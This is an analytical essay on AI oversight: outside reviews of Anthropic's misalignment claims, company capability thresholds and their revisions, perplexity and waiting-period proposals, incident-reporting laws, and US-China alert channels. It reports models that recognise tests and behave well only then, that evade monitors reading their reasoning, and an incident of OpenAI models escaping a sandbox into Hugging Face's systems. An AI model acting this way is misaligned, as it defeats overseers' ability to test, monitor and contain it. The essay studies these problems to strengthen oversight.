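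Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they might pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

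METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report could therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But other researchers cannot check METR's judgement as mathematicians can check a proof. They have to rely on METR, which in turn has to trust that Anthropic showed it everything relevant.

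The judgement may also not last long. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, its developer needs a new safety argument for each more capable model.

OpenAI has begun to give outsiders closer access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as organisations that will work in a secure environment on the company's premises. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. This should be better than relying on a company's report. Still, an assessor who works there is more like a visiting astronomer than a second observatory, because OpenAI controls the equipment and decides who may use it.

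Castro's clearing house would help with this problem even if nobody agreed on a definition of AGI. It could hold evidence too sensitive to publish and compare it across companies. Its whistleblower channel would give outsiders some chance of learning that a company had left something out. But Castro would make participation voluntary, and a company with worrying results would have the most reason to stay away.

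### Models that can recognise a test

Even with complete access, a test predicts how an AI model will behave elsewhere only if the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested, and models do not always do so. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the company's safety tests, describes more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

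A machine can react to a test without any awareness. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls. The same cars emitted far more on the road. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a neural network could learn a similar pattern in training if test questions look different from real ones and the network is rewarded for behaving well on the test questions.

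Testers can greatly underestimate how often a model behaves harmfully if it recognises some of their tests. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction *r* of real tasks, but recognises a fraction *a* of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will then see the harmful behaviour in only *r*(1 − *a*) of their tests. If *r* is 1% and *a* is 90%, they will see it on average once in 1,000 tests instead of ten times, and there is a 37% chance that they will not see it at all in those 1,000 tests.

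When a search of *n* targets finds nothing, astronomers put the upper limit on the rate at 3/*n*. A tester who saw no harm in 1,000 tests could use this rule to put the rate of harm below 0.3%, but in this example the true rate is 1%. The correct limit counts only the tests that the model did not recognise as tests. If *a* is the share it recognised, the limit is 3/(*n*(1 − *a*)), which is 3% here because *a* is 90%. If the model recognised every test, the results would set no limit. Testers rarely know *a*, and they can underestimate it if a model's written reasoning does not mention that it has recognised a test.

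A star cannot cause this problem. The radio waves that reach a telescope from 200 light years away left before anyone had built a radio telescope, so they cannot depend on where astronomers point one today. This is why comparing the target with the background works. Even a hostile civilization that sent a deceptive message would have to fix its contents without seeing how astronomers checked them. A second observatory could record the same signal independently, whereas a second team testing an AI model may use questions that the model recognises just as easily.

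AI developers have an advantage over astronomers because they can examine the source. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, run the same model thousands of times, and measure the activity inside its network. But reading the reasoning is becoming less reliable. Fried reports that the first version of Astra was already harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI called the decline serious, though the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested also monitoring the network's internal activity, or getting models to write out more of their reasoning. More written reasoning would help only if it reflected what the model was doing, so testers would still need a way to check it against the network's internal activity.

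## Thresholds that AI companies set in advance

AI companies have tried to decide part of their response to a model's test results in advance. They make if-then commitments, under which a company will add a stated safeguard or stop if a model reaches a stated level of ability. Astronomers wrote SETI's Declaration together, but each AI company writes its own commitments, judges whether they apply, and can rewrite them.

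### Where the idea came from

Holden Karnofsky gave the best-known account of these commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from it. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on this rule, because a sceptic who expects it never to apply gives up nothing by accepting it. Companies also do not have to pay for safeguards that their present models are too weak to need.

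By then companies were already making such commitments. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic had similarly committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

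### One threshold from each company

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The table lists one capability threshold from each.

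| | Anthropic: AI research | OpenAI: "critical" hacking ability | Google DeepMind: help with cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one | A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | A model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Test | A judgement from several kinds of evidence | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | Early-warning tests, with an alert level set below the threshold |
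| Who decides | Company leaders; a trust that helps choose the board can request outside review | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Response | A published report on the risk and the countermeasures | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | A written safety case before release, and tighter security for the weights |
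| Exception | A delay is required only if leaders think that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Safeguards may change if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones | Adoption may depend on whether other companies do the same |

None of these triggers is as clear as the price limit in an auction. Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of changes to the policy that readers could interpret its trigger, a doubling of the rate of progress, as a doubling of either researchers' productivity or the overall growth of AI's abilities. The first may not produce the second, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the second interpretation.

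Two months earlier, the company had decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross an earlier version of this threshold. But the threshold was becoming harder to apply as models got closer to it. The company admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Google DeepMind deals with this by setting alert levels below its thresholds. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert level for cyberattacks, but the company judged that the model was still below the threshold. An early alert gives a company time to prepare, but it also lets the company argue after every alert that the threshold is still some way off.

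Of the three triggers, only OpenAI's includes an explicit halt. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level. Releasing it was consistent with the 2025 text only if the company had first specified what safeguards would be adequate and then met that standard, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has done both.

All three exceptions concern competitors. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) links the company's exception to growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI would adjust its safeguards only if it first confirmed that the danger had changed, acknowledged the adjustment publicly, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Even so, such clauses mean that one careless company could release all the others from part of their promises, much as a single optimistic group can send a message to the stars on everyone's behalf.

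### What happened when the promises came due

In its first framework, OpenAI promised not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company dropped this rule in April 2025, and that safety experts were divided over the new version. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old rating already took safeguards into account and OpenAI still has to judge that its safeguards are sufficient before it releases a highly capable model. But "sufficient" is much vaguer than "medium", which was a level on a published scale. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new text clearer and better organised, but criticised it for hardly specifying how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked.

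Anthropic's early lapses were minor. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models. The standard had already excluded theft by the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the new version excluded theft by any sophisticated insider or any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the change minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

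The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its general promise to pause (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. In exchange, it promised to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" with detailed goals, and regular Risk Reports covering all its deployed models.

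Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model was above or below a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. Governments had moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting weights from the best-equipped states, were probably more than any single company could achieve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors went ahead.

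Chris Painter of METR told the same magazine that he understood the decision but worried that if thresholds weren't fixed, danger could rise a little with each model without ever setting off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument has some force. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and they would not slow down when it stopped, then stopping would leave the most advanced models with less careful companies. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. It had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, so its pledge depended on an unwritten condition. A company that will stop only if others do should say so at the start and name them, rather than add the condition when it reaches the threshold.

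The new policy improved on the old promise in one way, by giving critics more evidence, though they cannot make the company act on it. Outsiders can examine a published Risk Report, and METR's October 2026 criticism of Anthropic's monitoring came from such a review. Under an April 2026 amendment, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request these reviews and must approve the reviewers.

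Anthropic has also published at least nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of which took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. SETI's Declaration has had three versions in 37 years. Frequent revision is partly a sign of care, since AI changes faster than SETI and Anthropic lists its changes publicly, but it also makes each version a weaker restraint.

### An ability that no threshold names

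An if-then commitment covers only the dangers that its drafters thought of. For example, The Decoder reports that OpenAI applies its full set of rules to an ability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. An unexpected ability will usually fail the first two tests, because nobody has worked out how it could cause harm or how to measure it.

OpenAI puts less understood dangers, such as a model that copies itself to other computers, into separate "research categories" while it develops tests for them. In its first framework, it also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns". Both are sensible plans for studying a surprise, but neither determines what happens to the model in the meantime.

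Anthropic comes closer to a general rule. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", and in May it refined its procedure for updating its assessment of a single model between regular reports. The April statement permits a pause but does not require one, so Anthropic would break no promise by continuing development. When its Mythos model turned out in April to be unexpectedly good at hacking, Anthropic restricted it. This shows that a company can respond well without a rule, but not what Anthropic would do under more pressure.

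A model can also unexpectedly cross a threshold that a company did name. Anthropic's original policy called for a safety buffer, with tests meant to give warning early enough that even a model trained with six times as much effective computing power would not cross the threshold unnoticed. In October 2024 the company conceded that it could not make such predictions with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but that reasoning fails if they jump suddenly.

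None of the three companies has published a rule that requires a halt just because a result is surprising. A short rule could require a company to write down the scores it expects before testing a model. If a result were far above the forecast, the company would keep the model from customers and out of its own research for a fixed number of days while outside evaluators examined it. This would treat the result as astronomers treat a candidate signal. The forecast needs to be written beforehand because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected the result.

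### Limits based on prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a trigger based on pretraining loss rather than on named abilities. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over many tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

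*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki proposes this because he expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7. He does not know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

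OpenAI's Greg Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That would be true if each company judged its own safeguards, but a rising limit could still hold a company back for years if somebody else could refuse permission to raise it.

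Perplexity would be a clearer trigger than any in the companies' existing policies, but it is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average losses per token are 0.71 and 0.56, and the second model appears far past a limit that the first has not reached. Companies could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, if they also used the same passages.

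Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's figures in return. But he raised three objections, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

His first point is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers during post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on a general index of ability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model.

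He also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same point with an absurd example: a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that model would appear weaker than it was because it would predict ordinary text badly.

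Kaplan's last objection is the most serious, because it implies that the limit could make models more dangerous. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

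Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* is an attempt to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models with published weights, abilities at a constant perplexity still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading companies, a year's normal progress would take nearly two years under a fixed limit, with a range of 16 months to almost three years. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown to expect, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

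These objections do not make the proposal worthless, because halving the speed of progress would be a large effect for a single number to have. Pachocki himself had acknowledged that companies are hard to compare and that some advances happen outside pretraining. Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The second and third are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could distort the results.

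### Delays and waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a limit based on time. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

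Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders had trouble judging his claim. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. Another answered that employees would expose such a trick. Either way, it was the kind of unilateral delay that the company had stopped promising in February. It suggests that a leading developer can wait for weeks by itself, though perhaps not for years.

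The six-week delay may have very little effect on AI progress. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. The group suspects that its model's figure is slightly too low. But Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. If the company's weights are much harder to steal in January than they were in November, the delay was worthwhile even if it hardly postponed dangerous abilities.

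Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days. Unlike a capability threshold, a waiting period applies whatever the model can do, so it gives people time to notice anything unexpected. However, Anthropic's wait covers only one use of the model, and the company decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

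Two groups have estimated what such waits would achieve:

| Measure | AI Futures Project | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for most white-collar work | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days for superintelligence |

The estimates are not independent, because *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model. The total delay can be longer than a single waiting period because companies would wait again after each new model. It does not grow much longer, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both groups assume the rule stays in force throughout, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment.

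In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85.

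Limits on computing power might achieve more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computers and that an independent auditor check these disclosures. The proposal would then cap the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year. An auditor can measure the physical work that computers do, so this trigger would be easier to verify than one based on a model's abilities. But companies would have an incentive to label research as safety work when it also made models more capable.

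Lifland supports the waiting period but disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is also an if-then commitment, but outsiders can't observe its trigger, which is a change of mind inside the company.

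## Duties to report, in law and between states

A company that judges for itself whether it has crossed a threshold can usually also decide whom to tell. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have started to limit that choice, mostly with rules that resemble accident reporting. Developers have to report serious harm within days, but they can often keep a model's unexpected ability to themselves for months if it has not hurt anyone.

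### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, who must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
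- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the amendment aligned some of its key definitions with California's, and New York now also uses the term "critical safety incident". The original version was broader. According to Mondaq, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request or an outsider gaining access to its weights.

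The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, as draft guidance notes (European Commission, 2025). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets a different reporting deadline for each kind of harm.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code |
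|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights |
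| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's 24-hour warning goes to the police or another suitable authority. The EU fine is for breaking the AI Act, since the Code of Practice is optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026.

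The lists differ most on security breaches. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California does not count a break-in like that as a critical safety incident if it injures nobody, does less than $1 billion of damage and involves no deception of the developer. The theft of a model's weights does not count either unless somebody is hurt. The EU code covers both cyberattacks and stolen weights without requiring an injury, although Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

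New York's 72-hour deadline may not be stricter than California's 15-day deadline, because of when the 72 hours begin. According to the governor's memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, they begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If a company discovers a problem on 1 March and takes three weeks to decide that it was a critical safety incident, California's deadline would be 16 March and New York's would be 25 March. However, the company might argue in California too that it had not "discovered" an incident until its investigation was over. The EU code handles this better, because a company has to report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. This is like having to report a candidate signal in SETI, whereas New York's rule may let a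 company wait for the equivalent of a confirmed detection.

The American penalties are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York originally set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the latter about $300 million. In California, smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause on civil penalties names only large ones.

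### A dangerous test result when nothing has gone wrong

Suppose that in December 2026 a large developer tests an unreleased model and finds, to its surprise, that the model can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The weights are secure, and nobody outside the company has used the model.

| Duty | Does it depend on harm or a breach? | When the authorities would hear |
|---|---|---|
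| California: incident report | Yes, except for deception | They would not |
| California: summary of risks from internal use | No | Within about three months, if the company's risk assessment covers this |
| California: public report on a new model | No | On release |
| New York: incident report | Mostly, if its definition matches California's | They would not |
| EU: incident report | Yes | They would not |
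| EU: report on the model | No | By release, or after an update if the model is already on sale |

None of California's four kinds of incident fits, because the model has hurt nobody and deceived nobody. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, since it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. The Legislature wrote in the law's preamble that reporting should help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, yet its definition of an incident oddly leaves out nearly all such capabilities.

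The exception is deception, which a company may have to report within 15 days if a model misleads its monitors during ordinary work. The company does not have to report the same behaviour if it appears in a test designed to look for it. There is a good reason for this, because companies might run fewer tests if they had to report every alarming result to the government. But it also means that the most careful companies will have no duty to report many of the dangers they find, because they will find them through testing.

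The duty most likely to apply requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. If the company sent its last summary just before the test, the state might not hear about the result until March. The company can also set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. And if it sees a risk only from future customers using the biological ability, it could argue that the result has nothing to do with internal use.

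SB 53 also makes the voluntary thresholds described earlier partly enforceable. A large developer must publish a framework that includes its thresholds and comply with it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company had promised to pause at this level of biological ability, it would have to pause or change the framework. It can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

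The EU code requires more before any harm occurs. Companies that sign it must run open-ended tests for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", and they may continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest risk level any of their models has reached. This estimate resembles the written forecast that would help a company recognise a surprise, but a signatory can give a wide range of dates and does not have to halt if a model passes that level earlier than expected.

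If the model in the example were already on sale, and had gained the ability through new tools or further training, the company would have to update its report to the AI Office. It would have to finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" and deliver it to the AI Office within five business days of finishing. It would also have to finish the update before selling the changed model.

The full report on an unreleased model is due only by the time of release. But a company normally has to update the reports on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, and these reports must describe how its more advanced models may differ in ability. The AI Office might therefore learn in general terms that a more dangerous model was coming, without seeing the test result.

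California could close most of this gap with a simple amendment. It would add a fifth kind of "critical safety incident", a test result that crosses a threshold in the developer's own framework or far exceeds the developer's forecast, and require a confidential report within, say, 72 hours. Incident reports are already exempt from California's public records law, so reporting need not alert anyone who wanted to misuse the ability the test revealed. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year from January 2027, but "critical safety incident" is not one of them, so legislators would have to initiate the change themselves.

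### Employees and outside testers

If no rule requires the company in the example to report its result promptly, the authorities may depend on an employee to tell them. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. So a tester could report a dangerous ability even if the company had broken no law.

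The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such a report. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who used it monthly updates. Every quarter, they must share the complaints with directors and officers, except anyone accused in a complaint.

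These protections are strong but narrow. An engineer who happened to see the test result would not be a covered employee, although older California law protects anyone who reports a violation. The new provisions on catastrophic risk do not mention reporting to journalists or outside researchers. An employee would also have to judge whether an ability in a well-guarded model was already a "specific and substantial danger". A lawyer could reasonably argue that it would become one only when the company planned to release the model or had failed to protect its weights.

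New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, though the state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy company culture. The experts who drafted the chapter considered existing legal protection inadequate and asked the AI Office to create a dedicated reporting channel, which it opened in November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive mainly protects people who report breaches of the law, so it would be less help to an employee whose company had found something frightening but broken no rules.

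Outside testers can also report what they find. Under the EU code, companies should give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market and may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules. A company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It can delay longer if publication would materially increase the risk, as publishing instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon could well do. These provisions do not cover models that the company has not released.

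### The channel between Washington and Beijing

News of a dangerous ability may matter to other governments. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" (President Trump's preferred name for AI) and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council issued a nearly identical statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but used the term AI.

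Neither statement obliges either country to report anything in particular. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later, public statements still had not revealed who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has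 a new front* (2026).

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was only a means of communication. The two governments added a duty to report in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applied even before anyone had explained the incident. A similar promise for AI could cover a model that had escaped its developer's control and might be attacking the other country's computers.

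Such a promise would be harder to extend to a test result. A government that reported a new hacking ability would be telling its main rival about a possible weapon, and the rival might try to steal the model. An alert about an escaped model is easier to justify because the other country may already be in danger, and without an alert it could mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. The governments could begin with routine test messages and practice alerts, which would reveal no secrets.

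### The Paris Call and the UN

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signatory could therefore take months to warn the others about a serious incident without missing a deadline.

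The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. This weakens the alerts, because these four have not promised to send any and the signatories have not promised to warn them. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so an alert from one of them could reach the French government before their own, unless an American law or contract required the company to report it at home.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The call is not binding, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to pursue it for most of that year. SETI's Declaration names the Secretary-General among those who should receive a formal report of a confirmed detection,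 but neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a company to tell the UN about a dangerous AI model.

The United States is also unlikely to support the independent oversight that Guterres wants. When the White House announced the dialogue with China, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A framework without the United States could still bind American companies that sell their models in participating countries, as the EU's rules already do. It would have much less power over a model that a company kept in the United States for its own research.

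## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: an unexpected jump in hacking ability

In early 2026 Anthropic's tests showed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws. Reporting laws mostly leave out results like this, which are alarming but come before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. No rule required this, and the company made most of the important decisions as it went along.

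### Which steps followed a rule

During training, the model seemed likely to have very strong general abilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, this worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking an early version for harmful behaviour before staff could use it widely. Staff got access on 24 February. Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to find out how hackers could misuse its models, then tried this one on his laptop during a wedding in Bali and was staggered by the results, according to the opening of Bloomberg's account, carried in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*.

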